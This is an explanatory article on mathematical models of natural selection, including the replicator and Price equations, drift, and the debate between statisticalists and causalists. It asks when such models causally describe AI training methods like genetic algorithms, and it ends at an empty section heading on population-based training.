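# Models of natural selection applied to AI training

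## What is selection, and what do its equations say?

Models of natural selection are equations that track how a population's make-up changes when some of its members leave more copies than others. Biologists developed them in the twentieth century to express Charles Darwin's theory of evolution mathematically. They did so first in population genetics, which follows the frequencies of genes, and later in evolutionary game theory, which follows the frequencies of behaviours. Researchers have since used the same equations to describe the methods that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of those methods resemble breeding. A program keeps many candidate systems, discards the poor ones and copies the good ones with small changes. Other methods adjust a single system step by step, and their resemblance to evolution is harder to see.

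In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the long legs, so long legs spread over many generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that biologists use "selection" both for this whole cycle and for one part of it. The equations require the narrower sense, in which selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because some variants' traits lead them to leave more copies than others. The equations have separate terms for inheritance and the appearance of new variants.

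### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population evolves. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), Godfrey-Smith describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In Lewontin's 1978 restatement, offspring inherit traits rather than fitness.

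The conditions do not require any particular mechanism of inheritance, so a habit that children learn from their parents would meet them as well as a gene would. They do not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. He concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to species.

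For molecules, he cited an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They put RNA, a chain molecule that can carry genetic information, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new copies. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant's share of the mixture would stay the same. With the chemical, a mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would make up half the mixture after about 39 minutes, as long as the raw materials lasted.

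Philosophers have found gaps in the list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one from Samir Okasha. A trait may fail to spread even if parents with it have more offspring on average and offspring resemble their parents on average, because the parents with many offspring may be the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. Okasha therefore requires a positive association between how many offspring a parent has and what those offspring are like. The conditions also leave open how fast a population changes and where it ends up. Working those out requires an equation.

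### The replicator equation

Suppose a population consists of a few types, and every offspring is of the same type as its parent. Let pᵢ be the share of type i, and let wᵢ be its fitness, the number of copies each member leaves in the next generation. A member that survives counts as one of its own copies, so *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one.

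The number of individuals of type i is then multiplied by wᵢ in each generation. To turn numbers into shares, one divides by the new size of the whole population, which has grown by the average fitness w̄ = Σ pᵢwᵢ. The result is the replicator equation in discrete time:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ wᵢ / w̄

The prime marks the next generation. A type gains share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below, so doubling every type's fitness doesn't affect the shares. Here are three types with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitness 1, 2 and 4, which give an average fitness of 1.9. The last column lists each type's trait value, which the next equation uses.

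| Type | Share before | Fitness | Share × fitness | Share after | Trait value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 2 |

Type B's share rises slightly because its fitness of 2 is just above the average. One generation later the average has risen to 2.58, so B's share falls to 0.245 even though its fitness is still 2. Whether a type's share grows therefore depends on the other types in the population as well as on its own fitness.

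Many texts use a version in continuous time. If type i grows at the rate rᵢ, and r̄ is the average of those rates, then differentiating the share gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

A type's share grows in proportion to that share multiplied by the difference between the type's fitness and the average fitness. The discrete and continuous versions measure fitness on different scales. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) shows that the growth rate per generation is the logarithm of the discrete fitness, so a fitness of 1, meaning exact replacement, corresponds to a growth rate of 0. With the logarithms of 1, 2 and 4 (0, 0.693 and 1.386) as growth rates, the continuous equation gives the same shares as the table after one unit of time. If 1, 2 and 4 were used as the growth rates instead, type C would hold 75% of the population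 by then.

According to *Density dependent replicator-mutator models in directed evolution* (2019), Taylor and Jonker introduced this equation for games, and Schuster and Sigmund later observed that models from several fields of biology had led independently to the same form. The equation is useful because it applies so broadly, but for the same reason, finding it in a new system reveals little about how that system works.

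### The Price equation

Often the quantity of interest is an average, such as mean leg length, rather than the share of a type. George Price found a general expression for how such an average changes. In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published posthumously in 1995, he argued for a mathematical theory of every kind of selection, whether chemical, sociological or genetic.

An average can change in two ways, as *The 'algebra of evolution'* explains in a study of wild birds: some classes of individual become more common, or the value within a class changes. The derivation does no more than separate the two. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it as follows. Let zᵢ be the trait value of type i, so that the average is z̄ = Σ pᵢzᵢ. In the next generation let pᵢ′ be the share of the population that descends from type i, and zᵢ′ the average trait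 value among those descendants. The change in the average is

Δz̄ = Σ pᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ pᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ′zᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) zᵢ + Σ pᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Replacing pᵢ′ by pᵢwᵢ/w̄ and multiplying through by w̄ then gives the usual form of the Price equation:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with high trait values tend to leave more copies. E(w Δz), which biologists call transmission bias, is the average trait difference between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. It includes every change not caused by unequal copying.

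In the worked example, the average trait rises by 0.458, from 0.7 to about 1.158. The covariance between fitness and trait is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 2.2 − (1.9 × 0.7) = 0.87. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.9 gives 0.458, which is the whole rise. Transmission bias is zero because every copy is exact.

Price also wrote the covariance as the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. Here that is 1.43 × 0.61 = 0.87. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reads this as Darwin's argument in symbols, since there is no selection when the trait does not vary or is not associated with fitness. The formula is exact even though the fitnesses here, 1, 2 and 4, do not lie on a straight line.

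The replicator equation is a special case. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) derives it by setting the "trait" to 1 for members of a type and 0 for all others, so the trait's average is the type's share of the population. For type C, the covariance term is 0.2 × (4 − 1.9) / 1.9 = 0.221, which is the rise in its share from 0.2 to 0.421.

The derivation of the Price equation assumes no biology or other mechanism. The equation is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and critics consider this a weakness. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but argues that a child learning the game needs to know this. In his view, the equation defines selection but makes no predictions about it. Prediction requires a model of what determines fitness,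 and Frank agrees that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population over many generations.

The covariance term depends on both the fitness differences and how much variation remains in the population. In the worked example, the fitnesses stay at 1, 2 and 4, but the average trait rises by 0.458 in the first generation, 0.393 in the second and 0.232 in the third, because the variation runs out as type C takes over. So a biologist who uses "selection" to mean the fitness values and one who uses it to mean the covariance will disagree about whether selection has weakened.

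Frank distinguishes two uses of the equation, and the difference matters a lot for AI training. The deductive use starts from known fitnesses and calculates the next population. The inductive use starts from two populations and a record of which members descend from which, and calculates what the fitnesses must have been. The inductive calculation always gives an answer. If a flood had killed individuals at random and happened to leave the shares at 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421, the covariance term would still be 0.458.

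### Mutation and drift

Real copying is imperfect. The replicator-mutator equation adds a table of probabilities, in which Tⱼᵢ is the chance that an offspring of type j turns out to be of type i:

pᵢ′ = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ Tⱼᵢ / w̄

Each type now receives the exact copies of its own members plus the copies of other types that mutate into it. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) uses the common simplification that every type mutates with the same probability and that its mutants are spread evenly over the other types. When that probability is zero, the model reduces to the replicator equation.

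Suppose 10% of offspring mutate in the worked example. The new shares are 0.274, 0.318 and 0.408, and the average trait rises to 1.134 instead of 1.158. The selection term of the Price equation is still 0.458, but transmission bias is now −0.024. It is negative because more offspring have type C parents (42%), whose mutant children can only have lower trait values than they do, than type A parents (26%), whose mutant children can only have higher ones. Over many generations, type C no longer takes over completely but settles at about 84% of the population. At that point, selection raises the average trait by 0.137 each generation and mutation lowers it by the same amount. The population has stopped changing although selection continues, a possibility that Okasha's account allows and Lewontin's summary leaves out.

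Chance is the other complication. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that the replicator equation is valid only in the limit of an infinite population. In a finite one, luck also decides who leaves copies, and biologists call the resulting change drift. The standard description is the Wright-Fisher model, after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. The population has a fixed size N, and each member of the new generation draws its parent at random, with fitter parents more likely to come up. If p is the share that the replicator equation gives for a type, the actual share has mean p and variance

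p (1 − p) / N

This holds for haploid organisms, such as bacteria, which carry one copy of each gene. For organisms with two copies, such as humans, 2N replaces N.

Type C's expected share is 0.421, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in a population of 10,000 and 0.11 in a population of 20. In about 1% of populations of 20, type C's share would fall in the first generation even though it has the highest fitness. When all types have equal fitness, their shares still change by chance until one type has replaced the others.

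A change in the make-up of a population is therefore weak evidence of selection. The Price equation has the same problem, because its covariance term includes the effects of luck when computed from actual numbers of offspring. One can split each individual's fitness into its expected number of offspring and the deviation from that number, and count only the expected part as selection. But this requires deciding what number to expect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the formalism does not determine it. This is one source of a long dispute over whether selection is a cause or only a statistical summary.

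### Fitness that depends on what others do

So far each type has had a fixed fitness. But a behaviour's success often depends on how common the other behaviours are, which biologists call frequency-dependent fitness. Evolutionary game theory starts from this case. Individuals meet at random, each type plays a fixed strategy, and a table of payoffs determines fitness.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) illustrates selection with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 1 + 4x. Defectors earn more whatever x is, so their share grows until no cooperators remain. The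 average payoff falls as defectors spread, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

When a member's fitness depends on the other members of the population, selection can leave every member worse off than before. This cannot happen with fixed fitness and exact copying, because average fitness can then only rise, as it does in the worked example, from 1.9 to 2.58 to 3.20.

It can also make the outcome depend on the starting point. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone gets 1, and a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Stag hunters do better than hare hunters, and so take over, only if they start as more than two thirds of the population. If they start below that share, they die out. All stag and all hare are both evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of mutants with another strategy cannot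 invade. Formally, no mutant does better against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself, and any mutant that does equally well does worse against other mutants than the established strategy does against them.

When types do better the rarer they are, a population of them settles at a mixture in which all have the same fitness. The covariance term is then zero, although each type's traits still affect how many copies it leaves.

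### The vocabulary of machine learning

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. In many methods, a loss measures how bad the outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to each parameter, which together show which small change in the parameters would alter the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure needs only one network.

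In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected reward over the long run. Bloembergen and colleagues match these terms to those of evolution, so that reward corresponds to fitness, an action to a type, and a policy to the shares of the types in a population.

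The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (2025), rearranges the Price equation into a form that covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms. He says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis and that its derivation only uses notation to divide change into parts. Each training method has a correct equation of this kind, so having one doesn't show whether the method works by selection. Spiegelman's experiment gave evidence of selection beyond an equation. Molecules in the test tube left copies, one kind was copied faster than another for a known reason, and removing the chemical removed the mutant's advantage. To show that selection causes the changes in a neural network during training, one would likewise have to identify what is copied and what to alter to test the explanation.

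## When does a selection equation describe a cause?

A selection equation describes a cause if someone could alter the things its terms stand for, and doing so would change the outcome as the equation predicts. Fitting the equation to a record of past change cannot establish that it describes a cause because, as the flood example showed, some set of fitness values will fit any change in which no new type appears.

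### Fitness defined from the outcome

Frank builds this into his 2025 derivation. Writing q for a type's share, he defines its relative fitness as the share after the change divided by the share before:

w = q′ / q

With this definition the replicator equation becomes q′ = q × (q′/q), which is true of any numbers. Frank calls the definition tautological. The phrase "survival of the fittest" has the same difficulty, because it explains nothing if the fittest are simply whichever organisms survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out that the success of Darwin's explanation depends on what "fitness" means.

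Frank adds this purely descriptive use of the equation to the inductive and deductive uses he distinguished in 2012. Any change has a starting state, a rule and a final state, and people usually know or assume two of these and work out the third. In the descriptive use, the two states define the rule, whereas in the inductive use, people try to infer an unknown rule from the two states. Frank counts most learning algorithms as deductive because they start from a known rule.

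For Spiegelman's RNA, the doubling times predict when the resistant mutant will make up half the mixture, and a count at that time could prove the prediction wrong. But if someone computed the fitnesses from the count alone, the equation would fit any result.

For the same reason, Frank separates fitness from performance, the quantity that a process is supposed to improve. The two coincide only if nothing besides performance affects the shares. Suppose a program scores three types of candidate 1, 2 and 4, starts them at shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and copies them in proportion to their scores, except that no type may exceed 40% of the population. The top type would reach 42% without the limit, so it is held at 40% and the other two divide the rest. Its realised fitness is then 3.67 times that of the lowest type, although its score is 4 times as high. The replicator equation must hold with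 realised fitness, but it fails with the scores, which shows that something other than the score affected the shares. A claim that a score drives training is therefore testable only if the fitness in the equation is calculated from the score and not from the resulting shares.

### Bayes' rule is a replicator equation

Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of several hypotheses after new evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Frank shows that this is the replicator equation with likelihood in place of fitness.

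Someone takes a coin from a drawer of bent coins. It is type A with probability 0.5, type B with probability 0.3 and type C with probability 0.2, and the three types land heads with probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The coin lands heads. The likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so the new probabilities of the three types are 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. These match the shares after one generation in the earlier table of three types. If the coin lands heads again, B's probability drops to 0.245, as B's share did in the second generation.

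But there is only one coin here, and its type stayed the same while the probabilities written on paper changed. There is no population, and nothing leaves copies.

One can also apply the same rule by making real copies. A particle filter, which robots use to track their position, keeps a large set of guesses and replaces them after each observation. For the coin, one could write A on 500 slips of paper, B on 300 and C on 200. After the coin lands heads, one makes 1,000 new slips by repeatedly choosing an old slip at random, with probability proportional to its likelihood, and copying it. The new shares match Bayes' rule on average but vary from one attempt to the next, as in the Wright-Fisher model. The pencil calculation doesn't vary in this way, because it draws no slips. Both procedures have the same equation for the expected result, so one cannot tell from the equation which procedure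 someone used.

The identity is still worth having, because any theorem about one process holds for the other. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, offers a scale for how far such borrowing can go. His subject is the relation between games and the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single reinforcement learning agent, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. He distinguishes three strengths of correspondence:

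- In a definitional identity, the two models are the same object under two names, so there is nothing to prove.
- In an exact reduction, a theorem supplies a translation between different models that preserves the value of every strategy and therefore the solutions. The translation may have a price. A team whose members each see part of the situation can be recast as one planner, but the planner has to know the rules of the environment, which a team that is still learning does not.
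- In a structural analogy, the two models share a form, but the translation loses solutions or needs an assumption that often fails. Researchers often treat the other agents in a game as part of one agent's surroundings. That is correct while the others keep their policies fixed and wrong while they are learning too.

Garrido-Merchán complains that the literature is full of analogies stated as if they were identities. By his standard, one Bayesian update and one step of the replicator equation are a definitional identity, which is his strongest grade. His scale therefore measures how much mathematics can be transferred between the two things being compared. The coin example shows that even the strongest grade does not determine the mechanism.

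### Selection of and selection for

Even when things do survive or leave copies, the equation does not identify which of their traits caused this. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the relevant distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), a book with the same title as Price's essay. He illustrated it with a child's toy, a closed tube divided by shelves. Each shelf has holes, and the holes get smaller from the top shelf to the bottom one. The tube contains balls of several sizes. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When the tube is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, so every ball there is green.

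In Sober's terms, there was selection of green balls but selection for smallness. "Selection of" describes which objects got through, while "selection for" names the property that caused them to get through.

The Price equation cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of color when the two vary together. Suppose a child shakes a tube of ten balls, of which three are small and green and the other seven are neither. A ball's fitness is 1 if it reaches the bottom and 0 otherwise. If only the three small green balls reach the bottom, the covariance of fitness with smallness is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.21, and its covariance with greenness is the same. Finding out which property matters requires breaking the link between them. If the child paints the small balls red and some of the large balls green, then shakes the tube again, the small balls still fall to the bottom and the large ones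 stay at the top.

### The dispute over what the equations describe

Philosophers of biology agree that smallness causes a ball to fall through a hole, and that long legs may cause a wolf to catch a deer. They disagree about whether the terms in the equations, such as the fitness of a type or the amount of drift, refer to causes. On the traditional view, which Sober defended, selection and drift are forces that push a population's make-up one way or another. Mohan Matthen, André Ariew, Denis Walsh and Tim Lewens challenged this view in two papers of 2002. One of them, *The Trials of Life* (Walsh, Lewens and Ariew 2002), argued that selection and drift are not forces and that explanations in terms of them appeal to the statistical structure of a population. This position is now called statisticalism, and its opponents are called causalists. *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (Walsh, Ariew and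 Matthen 2017) is the fullest statement of the statisticalist position.

Their argument starts from two meanings of "fitness". The word can mean an individual's own tendency to survive and reproduce, which is a causal property of that individual, or the expected growth rate of a type, which they call trait fitness. The equations of population genetics contain only trait fitness. To predict how common long legs will be among wolves, one needs the growth rates of the long-legged and short-legged types, but not a record of which wolf had which cubs.

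They then argue that trait fitness depends on the size of the population, how much the number of offspring varies and the age at which individuals breed, as well as on the average of the individuals' fitnesses. For example, suppose the members of two types each leave two offspring and die, but one type breeds after one year and the other after two. Two years later, the first type has quadrupled and the second has only doubled, although the average number of offspring was the same. They also hold that one cannot define trait fitness from the actual individuals at all, because a model covers many populations that might have existed and the actual one is a sample from these. Similarly, a fair coin and a biased one can both give five heads in ten tosses, so the tosses alone don't determine the coin's bias.

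The central premise is that individual births and deaths cause all the change in a population. Each type's new share follows by arithmetic from which individuals died and which left offspring, so no further cause is needed. Walsh and colleagues compare this to the centre of mass of two particles. When one particle bounces off a wall, the centre of mass changes its motion at the same instant, but no signal travels to it from the particles. They also cite Erwin Schrödinger's account of a purple dye spreading through water. Each molecule moves at random, and more molecules leave the crowded region than enter it only because more are there to begin with, so the dye spreads without any spreading force.

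They add that the models also apply outside biology, for example to competing investments. Suppose someone divides savings 50 : 30 : 20 between accounts that pay 1%, 2% and 4% a year. The average rate starts at 1.9% and rises slowly, by about 0.013 percentage points in the first year, because the best account holds a growing share of the money. This increase equals the variance of the rates, and Fisher's theory of natural selection contains a closely related result. They argue that an equation that fits wolves and savings accounts equally well cannot be about the particular causes at work in either.

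Their last premise is that whether a population is under selection depends on the model one chooses. They imagine ten organisms of type H and ten of type T. In a warm year, each H leaves six offspring and each T leaves four. In a cool year, the numbers are reversed. Six of the next eight years are warm and two are cool. Each warm year multiplies the ratio of H to T by 1.5 and each cool year divides it by 1.5, so H ends up outnumbering T by about five to one, making up about 84% of the population.

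One can describe this as selection, because H left 5.5 offspring a year on average and T left 4.5, and a replicator equation with those fixed fitnesses predicts that H will make up 83% of the population. One can also describe it as drift, because in the long run warm and cool years are equally common and the types are equally fit, and these eight years were an unrepresentative sample. If each year is equally likely to be warm or cool, the chance of six or more warm years in eight is about 14%. Walsh and colleagues regard both descriptions as correct for different purposes. They argue that causes do not depend on how one describes a population, so selection and drift cannot be causes.

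From these premises they conclude that the equations predict and explain changes in a population without identifying the causes of those changes. They accept that organisms survive because of their traits, and that this process, which they call Darwinian selection, is causal and does not depend on how anyone describes it.

### The causalist reply

Reisman and Forber (2005) argue in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution* that A is a cause of B if a properly controlled manipulation of A leads to a systematic change in B. By this test, selection and drift are both causes, because experimenters can manipulate each of them and obtain different kinds of change in a population.

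Their main evidence is an experiment that the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957. They set up 20 populations of fruit flies, each starting with two variants of a chromosome at about 50%. Ten populations had 4,000 founders and ten had 20, and all were kept under similar conditions. About a year and a half later, one variant had become rarer in every population. Its share was between 20% and 35% in the populations with 4,000 founders, and between 16% and 47% in those with 20. Selection had changed all the populations in the same direction, and the number of founders had affected how much they differed from one another.

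A statisticalist can accept all these numbers. Each fly carries two copies of the chromosome, so 20 founders carry 40. By the formula for drift, the starting share then has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 4,000 founders. The greater scatter follows mathematically from the smaller sample, and the individual flies still did all the mating and dying. The manipulation also did not determine which way any one population would go. Forber and Reisman (2007), in *Can There Be Stochastic Evolutionary Causes?*, concede that someone who accepts their test might still doubt that drift in particular is a cause, though they argue that the doubts fail. Philosophers also disagree about what drift is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* reports, which makes the question harder to settle.

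The best causalist answer is that the mathematics applies only if the founders are a random draw. Both the randomness of the draw and the number of founders are facts about the cage that the experimenter controls. A similar answer applies to the claim that new shares follow from births and deaths by arithmetic. They do once the births and deaths have occurred, but a difference in fitness exists beforehand and makes some births and deaths more likely than others. Walsh and colleagues accept that air pressure causes a balloon to burst, although pressure is only the summed effect of many molecules. They reply that the molecules' motions cause the burst without logically entailing it. But the fitness differences in one generation do not logically entail the make-up of the next either.

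Causalists also have an answer to the warm and cool years. The two descriptions would conflict only if they were about the same range of weather, but one is about the eight years that occurred and the other is about weather in general. A single model that includes temperature gives both results and also predicts what would happen if someone heated the site. That seems enough to remove the contradiction. Walsh and colleagues are still correct on the narrower point that the labels "selection" and "drift" depend on which conditions a model treats as fixed.

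In *Natural Selection as a Population-Level Causal Process*, Millstein (2006) agrees with the statisticalists that selection takes place at the level of the population, but she holds that it is a cause. Selection happens when physical differences between individuals lead to differences in reproduction, so it requires more than one individual. Deulofeu (2023) observes that statisticalists and their opponents disagree mainly about the level at which causes are found. They do not seem to disagree about what would happen in any given experiment, so people who study AI training probably don't need to settle the dispute to answer their practical question, which is how a change to the training procedure would affect the trained system.

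### Darwinian populations by degree

So far the question has been whether a process is selection or not. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats it as a matter of degree. He starts from a minimal requirement close to Lewontin's three conditions, and then asks how a population that meets it scores on several further properties:

- how faithfully offspring resemble their parents
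- how much variation there is
- how far one individual's reproduction comes at the expense of another's
- whether similar individuals have similar fitness, so that small changes can add up
- how far differences in reproduction depend on what the individuals are like, as opposed to where they happen to be.

Godfrey-Smith plots populations in what he calls a Darwinian space, with these properties as its axes. Paradigm cases, which can produce complex adaptations, lie in one region. Marginal cases lie further out, where the equations still hold but explain less. If lightning kills the animals in one part of a field, the population changes and one can compute a covariance for the change, but the case scores low on the last property because nothing about the survivors explains why they survived. Godfrey-Smith treats drift and selection as differing by degree along axes like this one. His account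 suits AI training because engineers set many of these properties themselves. For example, they can choose whether to copy a network exactly or with large alterations, and how many variants to keep.

### Four checks for a training method

The arguments above suggest four things to find out before treating a selection equation as an account of what changes a trained system.

1. **Are there several variants?** They must exist at the same time and differ in some respect. If a method keeps only one network, someone has to say what else the variants are.

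2. **Are variants copied, with inheritance?** Somewhere in the procedure, one variant must give rise to more successors than another, and the successors must resemble it. In a computer program one can look for the step that does this.

3. **Does the trait cause the difference in copying?** This is Sober's question about the balls. One changes the trait in some of the variants, holds everything else fixed and sees whether they leave a different number of copies.

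4. **Do interventions change the outcome as the equation predicts?** One can intervene on fitness by shuffling the scores at random among the candidates before each round of copying. The expected share of every type should then stay where it is, and any improvement that remains must come from somewhere else, such as learning between rounds. One can remove variation by making all the candidates identical, which should bring the selection term to zero. One can also change the size of the population. If copying involves random draws, four times as many candidates should halve the scatter in the next generation's shares.

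Such tests are much easier on a computer than with a cage of flies, because a researcher can rerun the same training with one change. The table applies the checks to four cases, including the earlier Price equation example of a flood that kills at random.

| Case | Several variants | Copied with inheritance | Trait causes the difference | Interventions work as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegelman's RNA | Yes | Yes | Yes, resistance to the chemical | Yes, removing the chemical removes the advantage |
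| Random flood | Yes | Survivors persist unchanged | No | No, changing the trait has no effect |
| Bayes' rule on paper | Yes, as hypotheses | No | Nothing is copied | Only in part, as there is no population size to change |
| Particle filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, how well a guess predicts the data | Yes |

Interventions alone are not enough to show that selection is a cause. When someone applies Bayes' rule on paper, changing a likelihood beforehand changes the result as the equation predicts, so the equation does describe what determines the new probabilities. But the process it describes is a calculation, and calling it "selection" adds nothing to the description.

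A statisticalist would accept looking for variants and copies, but would add that the equations apply equally well where there are no copies. They would also accept asking whether the trait causes the difference in copying if "trait" means a feature of particular candidates, but not if it means an abstract type with a growth rate. The interventions are the most contested. A statisticalist would expect the same results as a causalist, but would deny that they reveal a population-level cause, especially when the intervention changes population size.

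## Do genetic algorithms and population-based training work by selection?

A genetic algorithm works by selection, and population-based training works partly by selection and partly by gradient descent. Both methods keep many candidates and copy the ones with better scores, so both pass the four checks. Between rounds of copying, a genetic algorithm changes the candidates at random, while population-based training also trains each one by gradient descent. In some systems built since 2025, a language model rewrites the candidates to improve them.

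### A genetic algorithm step by step

A genetic algorithm breeds solutions to a problem. Each candidate is a string of symbols that encodes one possible solution, such as a timetable or the shape of an antenna. Researchers often study the method on a problem whose answer they already know. For example, the candidates may be strings of 100 bits, each of which is 0 or 1, and a string's score may be the number of 1s in it. The program starts with random strings, which contain 50 ones on average, and repeats four steps:

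1. It scores every string.
2. It chooses parents. In truncation selection, only the top part of the population, such as the top half, can become parents. In tournament selection, the program draws two strings at random, makes the better one a parent and repeats this until it has enough parents.
3. It combines the parents by crossover. In the simplest version, each bit of a new string comes from one of two parents at random.
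4. It mutates the new strings by flipping each bit with a small probability, such as 1%. The new strings then replace the old ones.

The strings differ, and the program copies some into the next population more than others. Changing a 0 to a 1 in one string makes that string more likely to be a parent. If someone shuffles the scores among the strings before the program chooses parents, the average should stay near 50 however long the program runs.

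A string's fitness here depends only on how its score ranks in the population. In a population of 20, the best string wins an average of 1.95 out of 20 tournaments and the worst wins 0.05, whether their scores are 51 and 50 or 90 and 10. Fitness can still be calculated before any copying takes place, so the replicator equation makes a real prediction.

### What population genetics predicts

Animal breeders have used truncation selection for a long time, and they predict its effect with the breeder's equation:

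R = h² S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. The response, R, is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that reaches the offspring. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection response*, an online text for animal breeders, derives this form from a more general one that also applies when breeders estimate an animal's genetic value from other information.

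The equation also applies to bit strings. The scores in the first population have a standard deviation of 5. If the top half become parents, they average 0.80 standard deviations above the population mean, or about 54 ones. A child gets half its bits from each parent, so on average it has as many ones as its parents do. Heritability is therefore 1, and the next population should average about 54 before mutation. Mutation then lowers the average by about 0.08, because it flips slightly more ones than zeros. In the Price equation, the gain of 4 is the selection term and the loss of 0.08 is transmission bias.

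Heinz Mühlenbein and Dirk Schlierkamp-Voosen applied this calculation to many generations in *Predictive Models for the Breeder Genetic Algorithm* (1993). The gains shrink as the strings become more alike. For strings of n bits that start half filled with ones, and without mutation, the number of generations until every bit is 1 is about

(π/2) √n / i

where i is the parents' advantage in standard deviations. With 100 bits, this gives about 20 generations if the top half become parents and about 11 if only the top fifth do. Anyone can test the prediction by changing the cut-off.

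The formula assumes a large population. In a population of 20, the share of ones at any position should rise by about 4 percentage points in the first generation, but chance moves it by 11 points or more in either direction. Some positions will therefore lose all their ones, and only mutation can restore them. The average score is much more predictable. It should rise by about 4, give or take 1, because chance changes at the 100 positions largely cancel out.

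The breeder's equation takes heritability as given. Lee Altenberg asked what has to be true of heredity for a genetic algorithm to make progress. John Holland, who pioneered these algorithms, had proved the schema theorem. A schema is a pattern that many strings share, such as a 1 in the third position and a 0 in the seventh. Roughly, the theorem holds that a pattern spreads if the strings containing it score above average, unless crossover and mutation break it up too often. Many researchers thought this explained why genetic algorithms work. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) lists several exact versions that others derived later.

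In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995), Altenberg treated the schema theorem as a case of the Price equation and argued that it has no bearing on how well an algorithm performs. If every possible string were given a fixed score at random, high-scoring strings would still leave more copies and the theorem would still hold. But a new string's score would be unrelated to its parents' scores, so the algorithm would do no better than guessing. Altenberg used the Price equation to show that progress depends on a correlation between the fitness of parents and the fitness of the new variants they produce. This correlation also matters when a language model writes the variants.

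Population genetics also has a model for the case in which mutations are rare. Tiago Paixão and colleagues turned it into an algorithm in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015). If a new mutation either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, the population nearly always consists of a single type. One can then store one string instead of N, mutate it, and accept the mutant with the probability that it would have taken over a population of size N:

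(1 − e^(−2βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔ))

Δ is the mutant's score minus its parent's, and β is the strength of selection. In a population of 20, a helpful mutation with βΔ = 0.1 has an 18% chance of taking over, so chance eliminates it more than four times out of five. A mutation with no effect takes over 5% of the time, and a harmful one with βΔ = −0.1 does so 0.4% of the time. In a population of 200, the helpful mutation's chance is still 18%, but the harmful one's is practically zero. Paixão and colleagues found that accepting an occasional harmful mutation can help the search cross a valley of low scores between two peaks.

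This algorithm fails the first check if judged only by the computer's memory, which holds one string and one mutant. It simulates the outcome of selection in a population without simulating the population itself. The equation gives the correct average result, just as Bayes' rule worked out on paper matched a particle filter in the earlier coin example.

### Population-based training

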